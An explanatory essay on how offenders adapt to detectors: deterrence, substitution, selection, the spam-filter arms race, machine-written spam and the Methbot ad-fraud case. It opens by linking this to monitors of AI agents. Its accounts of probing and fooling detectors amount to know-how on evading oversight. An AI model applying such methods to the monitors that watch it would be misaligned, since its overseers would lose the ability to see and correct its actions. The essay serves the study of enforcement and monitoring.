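# Enforcement against what is easiest to detect, and how adversaries adapt: evidence from spam, ad fraud, bots and moderation, and its bearing on AI agents

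## Why catching the easiest cases changes the rest

Email providers, advertising networks and social media companies find most rule-breaking with classifiers, programs that sort messages, clicks or accounts into probable violations and everything else. The company then blocks the message, withholds the payment or suspends the account. No classifier catches every violation, and those it catches are mostly crude or similar to ones the company has caught before. Offenders can then stop, go elsewhere, or carry on in a form that the classifier misses. The number of violations a company catches may therefore fall sharply while the number it misses grows.

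Economists, criminologists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades, in settings such as tax returns, burglaries and spam. It now also concerns developers of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers watch these agents with classifiers or second models, called monitors, that read an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flag suspected misbehaviour.

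### What a detector catches and what it misses

Suppose a mail service handles 100,000 messages in a day, of which 1,000 are spam. Of the spam, 800 messages are of a crude type A and 200 are of a better disguised type B. The filter flags 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. These percentages are each type's *detectability*, the probability that the detector in use flags a violation of that type. The filter catches 720 messages of type A and 20 of type B, so its *recall*, the share of all violations that it flags, is 74 per cent. The 260 spam messages it misses are the *residual*, the violations that remain undetected. *Prevalence*, the share of all messages that are violations, flagged or not, is 1 per cent. If the filter also flags 60 innocent messages, 740 of its 800 flags are correct, so its *precision* is 92.5 per cent.

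Recall and precision both depend on the mail as well as the filter. Recall is an average over the mix of A and B, so it drops if the mix shifts towards B, even if the filter doesn't change. Precision depends on prevalence. With only 10 spam messages among the 100,000, in the same mix, the filter would catch about 7 and still flag about 60 legitimate ones, for a precision of roughly 11 per cent. Prevalence can change a lot in a short time. Fawcett's *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* cites one user's mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 per cent within a month.

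An enforcer can estimate precision by rechecking a sample of its flags. Recall is much harder to estimate because its denominator includes violations nobody has seen. Correcting for them requires evidence from outside the detector.

Enforcers have a good reason to go after the easy cases first. A spam filter gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. Fawcett points out that a missed spam message is only a slight irritation, while a wrongly deleted message may be important and leave no trace. An enforcer who takes this difference into account sets the threshold high and acts on the clear cases.

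### Four responses to enforcement

*Deterrence* means that offenders offend less, or stop, because of enforcement. Speed cameras are an example. Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, compared British roads before and after a fixed camera was installed, using sites that got a camera later as the reference group. Accidents near the camera fell by 17 to 39 per cent and deaths by 58 to 68 per cent.

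The same cameras illustrate *displacement*, in which the offence moves to another platform, country or channel, or in this case to another stretch of road. Tang found most of the benefit within 500 metres of the camera. Beyond 1.5 kilometres, Tang found signs of a rebound in collisions, as would be expected if drivers sped up once they were out of range. Tang calls the evidence for this rebound only suggestive, and the rebound did not cancel the overall gain.

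Firms in Ecuador are a clear example of *substitution*, where the same offender switches to an offence that is harder to detect. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than clients, banks and customs records showed. Most firms did not respond. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that the firms that corrected their returns declared more revenue, but also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of it. They most often put these costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not check without a full audit. Their taxable profit hardly changed. Honest mistakes might account for some of this, though 28 per cent of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

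Enforcement removes the offenders who are easy to detect, so those left are harder to detect even though none of them has changed. This effect is called *selection*. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, imagine an observer at a market who sees the price of tomatoes fall through the day and wrongly infers that tomatoes spoil within hours, when the price falls because the best ones sell first.

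Selection can lower a filter's recall quickly, even when the remaining senders don't change their behaviour. Suppose that each of the 1,000 spam messages comes from a different sender, that the mail service bans every sender it catches, and that the other 260 each send one message the next day as before. Eighty of them use type A and 180 use type B. The filter now catches 72 of type A and 18 of type B, or 90 out of 260, so its recall has fallen from 74 to 35 per cent. A day later it is about 14 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 10 per cent, the detectability of type B. Vaupel and Yashin derive the general result that when a population mixes easy and hard cases, each with a constant risk of removal, the overall rate of removal moves towards the rate for the hard cases.

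Somebody watching recall collapse like this might well conclude that the spammers had learned something. The way to tell is to look at absolute numbers. Selection alone can only shrink the amount of type B, here from 200 to 180, whereas substitution increases it. (This assumes that no new spammers arrive, and that somebody can count type B, which is the hard part.)

When the survivors reproduce, the result of selection can look very much like strategy. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the example of crop mimicry. Farmers who weeded by hand pulled up whatever they could tell apart from the crop, and over generations this left varieties of barnyard grass that closely resemble rice.

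Evasion is not inevitable. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a review of research on deterring crime, covers 69 studies that looked for displacement, of which 38 found some. Another 33 studies looked for the opposite, a fall in crime at nearby untargeted places and times, and 30 found it. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion*, a meta-analysis of policing concentrated on small areas, also reports no significant rise in crime in nearby areas.

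This evidence is mostly about places, though. Criminologists call substitution "tactical displacement", and the CREST reviewers found only a handful of studies that observed it, among burglars faced with better doors and pirates faced with better guarded ships. They also warn that many of the study designs are too weak to establish causation. A burglar who moves two streets away still appears in police figures, but one who adopts a method nobody notices may not appear in any records, so the scarcity of recorded substitution is weak evidence that it is rare.

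### When switching pays

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists their standard account of why offenders quit or carry on. A person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere, including on other offences with their own risks and penalties.

Applied to detection, the account runs as follows. Form $i$ of an offence earns $v_i$ if the detector misses it and costs the offender $L$ if the detector catches it, which happens with probability $p_i$. The expected value of form $i$ is then $(1-p_i)v_i - p_i L$. If moving from form A to form B costs $k$, the move pays when

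$$(1-p_B)v_B - p_B L - k > (1-p_A)v_A - p_A L$$

Suppose an offender earns 10 from A and 6 from B, so that without enforcement everyone would choose A. Anyone caught loses the earnings and pays a penalty of 5, and the detector catches 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. A is now worth −3.5, and B is worth 4.9 before the cost of switching. Quitting is worth zero, so offenders who can switch for less than 4.9 move to B and the rest stop. The same enforcement thus produces substitution among offenders with low switching costs and deterrence among those with high ones.

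Raising the penalty does less than one might hope. Increasing it from 5 to 20 lowers A's value to −17, but B is still worth 3.4, so anyone who can switch for less than that carries on. Keeping the penalty at 5 and catching half of B cuts B's value to 0.5. When both forms earn the same amount $v$, the condition for switching reduces to $k < (p_A - p_B)(v + L)$. The gap in detectability drives offenders from A to B, and a bigger penalty increases the effect of that gap.

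The cost $k$ is per offence. A spammer who pays once for a new disguise and uses it on a million messages has a $k$ close to zero, which is one reason to expect more substitution from automated offending than from burglary.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the modelling of this problem for classifiers. Existing methods could cope with data that changed over time, but not with data that changed because of the classifier. The paper sets up a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. For each message the filter would block, the adversary finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. This is the switching condition with $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$, because the original message is always blocked and the altered one never is.

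The test used mail from a linguistics list that included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of them. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Against this spammer, a filter designed to account for the added words missed 93, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed before the words were added.

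That result somewhat overstates how well the defender would do, because the model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the original filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. Dalvi and colleagues also ran their game over many rounds, and in the version where spammers add words, the game never settled. The added words came to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

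### One fall in catches, two explanations

The mail service in the earlier example, which caught 740 spam messages and missed 260, starts suspending the accounts behind the spam. Some months later, its filter catches only 150 messages a day, even though each kind of spam is as easy to detect as before. Two different situations could produce that number.

| | Type A | Type B | Caught | Missed | Recall |
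|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement | 800 | 200 | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| After, case one | 100 | 600 | 150 | 550 | 21% |
| After, case two | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 50% |

In case one, many spammers have moved to type B. Total spam is down by 30 per cent, but the amount that reaches users has more than doubled. In case two, both types have declined, as they would if spammers had given up, and users see 42 per cent less spam than before. The service sees the same 80 per cent fall in catches in both cases, so catch counts alone cannot show whether spammers were deterred or switched to type B. More extreme outcomes are also possible. With these detection rates, 150 catches are compatible with anything from about 17 missed messages, if all the spam is type A, to 1,350, if all of it is type B.

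The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024) states that the average fixed camera site generated 123 penalty notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. The auditors took this as a sign that cameras may have changed how people drive. They also found that the contractor was discarding a growing number of speeding events because the car had a missing or temporary number plate. It discarded 748,468 in the first half of 2023 alone, after growth that the auditors put at 5,356 per cent. It seems that some drivers had slowed down and that the city could no longer bill some of those who hadn't.

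Both trends have other possible causes. The programme grew from 140 school zones to 750 in 2019, and if the newer sites had fewer speeding drivers to begin with, the average per site would fall without anybody changing their behaviour. The cameras also began to run around the clock in August 2022, which pushed up the raw number of rejected events. The share of unreadable plates is a better guide than the number, and it was rising before the hours changed: Streetsblog's *Data Unreadable Plates Soared Last Year Foiling Speed and Red Light Cameras* (2023) gives 1.26 per cent for August 2019 and 4.72 per cent for August 2021. More recently the city has been replacing old cameras with more capable ones. Streetsblog's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse Than It Seems* (2026) reports a drop in unreadable plates from about 22 per cent in July 2024 to under 14 per cent in December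 2025. (The later figures are so much higher than the earlier ones that the two series probably count different things.)

New York can also count this kind of evasion, which most enforcers cannot do, because its cameras register a speeding car even when they cannot read the plate. A spam filter records the spam it misses as ordinary delivered mail.

### What to ask of each case

Analysing a real case starts with whether the enforcer targeted one form of an offence or the offender. An offender can switch to another form if only one is banned, but removing the offender stops every form, at least until they come back under a new name.

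Offenders' responses also depended on feedback, meaning any information about what the detector had flagged. Firms whose Ecuadorian notices gave the exact revenue figure the authority held raised their declared revenue by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, often to precisely that figure. Firms told only that a discrepancy existed raised it by 36 cents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hidden Cameras Make Safer Drivers* describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people facing visible cameras broke the limit most of the time when no camera was in view. Hidden cameras were far better at restraining drivers. In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, an attacker who could send test messages needed to add 30 words to get half the blocked spam through, while one who had to guess needed as many as 150.

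How much did offenders spend or lose by switching, in money, effort or earnings, and could they spread that over many offences? What changed afterwards, both in the offences caught and in measures that don't depend on the detector, such as complaints, prices or crashes?

Finally, a change in offending may have nothing to do with enforcement. Fawcett recalls a surge of spam in April 2003 for playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. It subsided quickly, and a company that had happened to install a new filter that month could easily have credited the filter for the decline.

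## Email spam: what spammers dropped and kept after filters learned their tricks

*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that spam grew from about 10 per cent of email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent by 2007. By then nearly every mail provider ran a filter, and only a small share of the spam reached anyone. Records of the contest between spammers and filters are unusually good, because volunteers saved millions of spam messages and the developers of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, published their rules. Researchers can therefore run a 2003 filter on 2009 spam, or a 2009 filter on 2003 spam, and see which tricks spammers gave up once a filter could recognise them.

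### How a rule-based filter scores a message

SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules. Each rule looks for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a badly formed header (one of the technical lines sent with an email), and adds points if that feature is present. If the total goes above a threshold, usually 5, the filter marks the message as spam.

The SpamAssassin project's 2003 list of scores for its 2.6 series is an example. In the filter's simplest setting, a forged message ID added 4.4 points to an email's spam score. Every email carries such an ID, and some bulk-mailing programs imitated Microsoft's Outlook Express but got the format wrong. Too many illegal characters in the subject line added 3.61 points, and a message written only in HTML, the code behind web pages, got 0.67.

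A message with the forged ID and nothing but HTML thus scored 5.07, just enough for the filter to mark it. Correcting the ID lowered the score to 0.67. A message with a corrected ID but illegal characters in the subject line scored 4.28 and still got through, though one more minor giveaway could have pushed it over the threshold. Whether a trick gets a message caught therefore depends on what else is in the message, and a spammer can sometimes escape by changing a single feature.

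### Six filters and twelve years of spam

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran each of six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2,223,353 spam messages received between 1998 and 2010. The messages came from spam traps, addresses that nobody uses for real mail. Everything that arrives at a trap is spam, so the researchers didn't need a filter to identify it. They switched off the rules that look senders up on blocklists, because they could not always recover the old lists, and tested only the rules about the message itself.

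Calais Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules an average message triggered. The count peaked around the year the release came out and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent to show a fall. They then checked which of the six releases matched the most rules on each message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, came first for more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. They concluded that spammers start to drop a tactic as soon as a new release detects it.

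Being "the best" is a weak measure, though, because a release stops counting as the best as soon as another matches one more rule, even if both catch the message. The two newest releases each caught at least 97 per cent of the messages in two groups that together made up 77 per cent of the collection. The fall from 65 to 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that release 3.2.0 had suddenly begun to miss a lot of spam.

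The figures for single tricks are more informative. These are some of the ones whose share of spam changed most:

| What the rule looks for | Year of release | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Outlook Express message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Message ID with twelve zeroes, left by a spam tool | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
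| Message only in HTML | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine's name built from its internet address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending machine's name made of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Most tricks became rarer after a SpamAssassin release that could detect them, but a minority held steady or spread. Five of the ten rising tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a sending machine gives when it connects to a mail server. SpamAssassin's 3.0 rules treat a name built from an internet address as suspicious, since home connections often have such names and mail servers usually don't. Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers in these years, which helped them stay ahead of blocklists. They probably accepted the risk of being detected by these names because being blocklisted was worse.

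The size of the penalty doesn't separate the tricks that died from the ones that spread. In the 3.0 series a name built from an address cost 3.3 to 3.5 points in the simplest setting, not much less than the forged ID had cost, and yet more spam had such names afterwards. An invalid date cost 0.04 points in the 2.6 series, which is next to nothing, and its share still fell from 23 to 4 per cent. (It may have cost more in 2002.)

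All these figures are also shares of a growing total. HTML-only messages fell from 28 to 18 per cent of spam, but their number rose if total spam grew by more than about 56 per cent over the same period.

### What spammers kept sending

Calais Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which releases caught them. In the largest group, 41 per cent of the collection, even the 2002 release caught more than half, and the newest ones caught nearly all. This group was probably spam that mentioned pills and Viagra without disguise. The releases up to 2005 missed most of another 36 per cent, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught almost all of it. Only the 2009 release could catch a further 12 per cent. No release caught more than a third of the remaining 11 per cent.

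Messages from all four groups appeared in every period. The type that the 2007 release had begun to catch still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, and undisguised spam made up about 20 per cent. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed in the old methods.

A trick that one filter catches 99 per cent of the time can still be profitable for a spammer. Sending another message costs almost nothing, and the penalty for a blocked one, $L$ in the switching condition from the previous section, is also close to zero. Many recipients have a different filter or an outdated one, so the trick may still reach them.

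SpamAssassin's developers seem to have focused on the most common spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues observe that the filter tended to gain rules for a type of spam once it passed about 10 per cent of the total, and to lose them when it fell below that. Version 3.0.0 removed 315 of the 591 rules in the 2003 release and added 187. Focusing on common spam is a sensible use of the developers' time, but it makes rare spam less likely to be caught, including old tricks whose rules have been removed. The 10 per cent pattern rests on only three groups of messages, and one of them only partly fits. The 2005 release caught just 22 per cent of the type that had become dominant around 2004.

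### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb had already studied how the use of these tricks changed over time, in a 2006 paper that used a single SpamAssassin release. They called it *extinction* when a trick declined to zero or nearly zero, and *coexistence* when spammers kept using a trick although filters detected it. They called trends that fluctuated or mixed the two patterns *complex*. Of the 495 rules they followed, 48 per cent showed extinction, 13 per cent coexistence and 39 per cent a complex trend.

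Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages that South African mail servers received between 2003 and 2007. They found extinction for 51 per cent of rules, coexistence for 31 per cent and a complex trend for 18 per cent.

The close match on extinction is less impressive than it seems, because Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the curves and Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Their method counted a rule as extinct even if the rule had never matched much spam, and it ruled out coexistence for any trick that was missing in the final month. Irwin and Friedman acknowledge that the filter version and the mail also differed. It's fair to conclude that both patterns are common, but the percentages depend heavily on the definitions.

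Neither study compared a trick's decline with the date of the rule against it. Calais Guerra and colleagues did this for one of Pu and Webb's examples, the use of HTML to break up or disguise words. By their dates, this trick spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year, about six months before SpamAssassin released its first rules against it in version 3.0.0, in 2004. They take the timing as support for the view that detection drove spammers away from the trick. SpamAssassin's rules came too late to have started the decline, but other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

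Illegal characters in subject lines are their example of coexistence. The trick became rarer at first after the 2003 release, then spread, and declined again only after 2008. In many cases it may not have been a trick, because badly written software produces the same characters when it sends subject lines in Russian or Chinese. A change in the languages of spam could therefore account for some of the rise.

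### Would the tricks have faded anyway?

Developers write a rule when they see a lot of some trick, and a trick chosen because it is common is likely to become less common later, even if spammers don't react to the rule. Suppose a bulk-mailing program gains and then loses popularity for reasons unrelated to filtering, so that its telltale header appears in 2, 6, 12, 6 and 2 per cent of spam over five years. Developers notice the header in the third year and release a rule at the end of that year. The header's average share is 6.7 per cent before the release and 4 per cent after it, a fall of 40 per cent.

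The before-and-after figures look a lot like this. Each of the ten declining tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list had been in at least 11 per cent of spam, and each of the ten rising ones in 3 per cent or less. Some of this is arithmetic, since a trick with a 1 per cent share cannot lose ten percentage points. But the figures would also look like this if tricks came and went regardless of filters. Each release did best on the previous year's spam, but the developers had written its rules from that spam, which would explain the result even if spammers had not reacted.

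Another problem is that the rules for seven of the ten declining tricks appear in the 2002 release, the oldest in the study, and some may well date from earlier releases. If so, the line between "before" and "after" could fall long after the filter first caught those tricks.

The sharp change between 2006 and 2007 may have come from how the archive collected spam rather than from what spammers did. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, studied the same archive up to 2013 and found a spike in volume in 2006. The archive's owner attributed the spike to a single trap that accepted mail for any name at its domain. It took in more and more spam, mostly duplicates, until the owner disabled it after 2006. Nobody seems to have checked whether that trap's mail had an unusual mix of tricks, but if it did, disabling the trap would have changed the archive just as release 3.2.0 came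 out.

Other work from the period found that spam changed slowly. In ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to a mailing list of anti-spam researchers, Terry Sullivan reported on about 2,500 messages spanning two and a half years and wrote that spam does change, "but *very* slowly". Sullivan's full analysis, from 2004, condensed the results of SpamAssassin's rules into two composite measures. According to a summary by Calais Guerra and colleagues, the measure that stayed stable over time held 70 per cent of the information in the rule results, and the one that changed held 16 per cent.

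The messages came from a single collector, Thomas Juntunen, who told another mailing list that he had saved all his spam since late 2000 and run it through SpamAssassin 2.6.1. The fixed set of rules is a bigger weakness than the small sample, because Sullivan's measures would have missed most of any shift to tricks that the 2.6.1 rules did not cover.

A better test is to follow one rule from the day it became public. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by one of SpamAssassin's developers, does this. The rule looked for a recognisable pattern that some spam tool produced in the marker separating the parts of a message. It matched 17.46 per cent of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. Anyone could read the rule in SpamAssassin's public code from May 2004, and version 3.0.0 put it into use in mid-September of that year, adding about 4 points to the spam score of each message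 it matched.

The pattern held steady for the four months from May to the September release, though it should have started to disappear in May if spammers had been reading the code. It declined slowly after the release, and in May 2005 the rule was still catching a good portion of spam. The developer guesses that the decline was slow because many spammers used pirated mailing software and could not get updates, and because SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with the filters at AOL, then a very large provider.

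The first guess might also explain why some tricks disappeared suddenly. If most of the forged Outlook Express IDs came from one popular program, a single update to it could have removed the trick from a fifth of all spam. A few software sellers would then have done the adapting, and most spammers would have changed tactics without knowing it.

### The faster reaction at Hotmail

Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, provides stronger evidence that detection makes spammers switch tricks. Goodman and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, compare two ways of hiding a word such as "free" from a filter that reads HTML as plain text. Spammers can replace a letter with its numeric code, which the recipient sees as the letter, or split the word with an invisible comment or tag.

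Numeric codes for ordinary letters are easy to detect because legitimate mail hardly ever uses them. They appeared in 5 per cent of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. Hotmail and other providers began to detect them, and by 2004 their share had fallen to 0 per cent. Splitting can take many forms, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7 to 15 per cent over the same year.

The two tricks served the same purpose and started from similar levels, so a general shift in what spammers sold or which languages they wrote in would probably have affected both. The main known difference between them is how easy they were to detect. This comparison is therefore less vulnerable to the peak problem than SpamAssassin's before-and-after figures. But it covers only two tricks, which Goodman and colleagues chose to illustrate a point. They also could not follow individual senders, so the users of numeric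 codes may have switched to splitting or left the business while other spammers grew.

Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on a broad range of past spam, but spammers had adapted to them within a week of deployment. That speed suggests that spammers were testing the filter, because it would have become less effective only gradually if old tricks were just falling out of use. Spammers could open their own Hotmail accounts, send trial messages to them until one arrived, and keep watching those accounts during a bulk mailing. Goodman and colleagues give no figures for these episodes, so the claim that spammers adapted within a week rests on their experience of running the filter.

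Spammers seem to have adapted much faster to Hotmail's filter than to SpamAssassin, even though Hotmail's filter was secret and SpamAssassin's rules were public. This was probably because a message that beat Hotmail's filter could reach hundreds of millions of people, while SpamAssassin ran on many separate servers, each with its own settings. The early history of Microsoft's filters fits this explanation. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and didn't update it for many months. Words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time, and spammers learned to avoid them only as filtering became widespread.

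This also suggests that spam traps understate adaptation. Trap addresses collect mail from spammers who send to everyone, and a spammer who tunes messages to one provider's filter has no reason to write to them. Sullivan's group disagreed to some extent. It compared several collections and found that everyone got much the same spam, with targeted messages a tiny part of the volume. Both views could be right if the spammers who tuned their messages sent a small share of the mail.

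### Harder to catch, or only different?

Goodman and colleagues write that spam changed quickly in response to filters, but that even at Hotmail they could not tell whether it was getting harder to catch or whether spammers were rotating between tricks.

Tests of spam filters suggest that spammers rotated their tricks rather than making spam steadily harder to catch. In a public evaluation that Cormack coordinated, old and new filters did about equally well on old and new mail, so recent spam was not harder in itself. Yet a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail even a few weeks older. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, likewise found that the filter's effectiveness stayed roughly level over two years while both the spam and the filter changed. In 2010 Calais Guerra and colleagues saw a rise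 in the kind of spam that SpamAssassin's 2007 release recognised best. They suspected that spammers had noticed the newer release was worse at catching it. In the simulated game in *Adversarial Classification*, the spammer similarly went back to words that no longer looked suspicious.

Image spam looks more like an escalation. Spammers put their text into a picture, where word filters could not read it, and at first hosted the picture on a website so that they didn't have to send it with every message. Providers blocked most web images, so spammers embedded the pictures in the mail, which used more bandwidth. When providers began matching identical pictures across messages, spammers varied each picture at random, and some cut it into pieces that came together only on the recipient's screen. Goodman and colleagues considered the result especially hard to identify automatically. Each step helped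 the spammers, but most also made their work more complicated or expensive.

Filters may also have changed who was sending spam. *Spam*, a history by Brunton (2013), argues that filters and new laws drove out people who were simply selling things and left the business to criminals. Ordinary sales language and legal disclaimers became liabilities because filters had learned to recognise them. With fewer messages getting through, each success had to earn more, which favoured identity theft and credit card fraud over cheap pills. The book provides no measurements, but its account is consistent with the disappearance of some tricks. At least two of the ten rules with the largest declines detected instructions for getting off the mailing list, which a semi-respectable advertiser would include but a thief would not. These rules may have declined because such advertisers left, even if no individual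 spammer changed methods. Spam could also have done more harm even as the number of messages fell.

### From words to senders

These rules lost their importance long ago. By 2007, many researchers had already turned from the wording of a message to its sender, which is harder to disguise. Providers shared blocklists of internet addresses that sent spam. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was blocked, then moved to the next. Others rented hijacked home computers, which at least one operator offered for $3 a month each, a very low switching cost in terms of the earlier model.

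As blocklists got better at stopping hijacked computers, spammers began using these machines to log in to Hotmail, Yahoo and AOL accounts and send their mail from there, according to an anti-spam worker in Microsoft's *today is my 8 year anniversary of fighting spam*. This made the spam harder to block, because a provider can hardly block all mail from Hotmail.

Sender authentication, which lets the receiving server check that a message really comes from the domain in its address, had a similar start. At first, more spammers than legitimate senders used SenderID, an early version from 2004. Spammers registered new domains and set up records that correctly showed their mail came from those domains. Goodman and colleagues point out that authentication was never meant to stop spam directly. It makes impersonating a bank harder and lets filters build up a reputation for each domain.

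The large providers made authentication compulsory much later. Google and Yahoo have required it from bulk senders since February 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Gmail defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. A spammer can still comply by registering a new domain, as in 2004, but a bad reputation now stays with that domain whatever the messages say, so rewording them is no longer enough to escape it. A drop in unauthenticated mail after such a rule would show that senders had complied, but not that spam had fallen.

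### Machine-written spam

The wording of spam has meanwhile become very easy to change. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious messages that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. To measure how often these programs wrongly flagged human writing, they used mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written.

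By April 2025, at least 51 per cent of the spam in the collection was machine-written. The figure for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, was 14 per cent.

Spammers took up language models because they became available, not because filtering changed, though evasion may still be one of the uses. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows spam messages that appear to be reworded versions of one another, and suggests that attackers test which variants get past filters and attract clicks. Spammers have long varied their messages to get past filters that compare new mail with known spam. They used to do this by inserting random text, but a language model can vary a message while keeping it readable.

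The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer errors than those written by people, but conveyed about as much urgency. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their mail, without changing their strategy, and that this makes spam harder to detect. The study doesn't establish that AI makes spam harder to detect, because it covers only messages that Barracuda caught. It can't show how much machine-written spam got through, or whether such spam gets through more often than spam written by people. Machine-written messages could make up more than 51 per cent of all spam if language models help with evasion, or less if they leave traces that Barracuda's filter picks up.

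The ability to write a different message to each person may matter more than better grammar. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a program searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, and the advantage was consistent whether people or language models had written the generic version. Personalising a message added minimal cost. A filter that looks for copies of known spam also has very little to match in messages like these.

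## Advertising fraud: from data centres to infected home computers

Researchers have had to infer spammers' motives from the spam itself. For two large advertising frauds, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), American prosecutors obtained the fraudsters' own messages, to-do lists and accounts, which show what they knew about the detectors and how much they earned. Methbot ran in data centres until a security firm exposed it in December 2016. 3ve, which came to light in 2018, used hundreds of thousands of infected home computers, which are harder to tell from real customers. The dates in the court records make it hard to believe that infected computers simply replaced data centres after Methbot was exposed, although the order in which the two frauds came to light suggests it.

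### How a fake view earns money

When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, a company called a supply-side platform auctions the space in the milliseconds before the page loads. Demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. The winning advertiser pays for the view, each intermediary takes a fee, and the publisher receives the rest.

The advertiser sees only data about the viewer and the page. A fraudster who sets up as a small advertising network can program a computer to open an almost blank page, label it as part of a well-known newspaper's site, and auction the space as if a person were looking at it. The advertiser is the victim of this fraud, not the offender as in scam advertising. Even a video advertisement brings in only a cent or so per view, so the fraudster needs millions of views a day, which are easy to notice if they come from one place.

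The industry divides fake traffic by how hard it is to detect. Lists and simple rules are enough to catch *general invalid traffic*, such as visits from a program that identifies itself as a bot or from the address of a known data centre. *Sophisticated invalid traffic* imitates people, and finding it takes deeper analysis, such as comparing many signals from the same browser. The same bot can fall into either category, depending on whether its address is on a list.

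AppNexus, a large advertising exchange, shrank when it started rejecting invalid traffic in 2015. According to AdExchanger's *6 Months After Fraud Cleanup, AppNexus Describes Impact On Its Exchange*, the number of ads sold fell by more than 90 per cent between December and September, while the average price per thousand views rose from under 20 cents to $1.60. The price rise doesn't prove that the remaining views were better, since removing the cheapest views raises the average anyway. The figures also don't show whether the sellers of the rejected traffic gave up or took it to another exchange.

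### Methbot: data centres that looked like homes

Aleksandr Zhukov and four associates started Methbot in September 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021; several of the others have not stood trial. They rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres in Dallas and elsewhere. A list of data-centre addresses would normally have caught these servers, so the group leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and put false entries in the register of who holds each one, making the servers look like home computers using large American internet service providers (ISPs). In May 2016 one of them told a leasing company to change the recorded use of about 261,000 addresses from "commercial" or "datacenter" to "ISP".

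The group also tried to make the bots behave like people. In October 2014 Sergey Ovsyannikov, who bought some of Methbot's fake traffic for his own companies, warned that the bots' browsers lacked a language setting that detection software checked for. The same month the group began trying to make mouse movements more realistic, which took over a year. A to-do list from June 2015 included making about 40 per cent of the fake users appear logged in to Facebook. Two months later Zhukov planned to study the filters of particular security firms. In October 2016 he found that one firm didn't flag the traffic, and he called the scheme "magnificent".

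This is much more direct evidence of deliberate evasion than the spam archives contain. Most of it dates from well before anyone exposed Methbot, so the fraudsters were preparing for detection they expected. An enforcer who looked only for changes after a crackdown would have missed these preparations.

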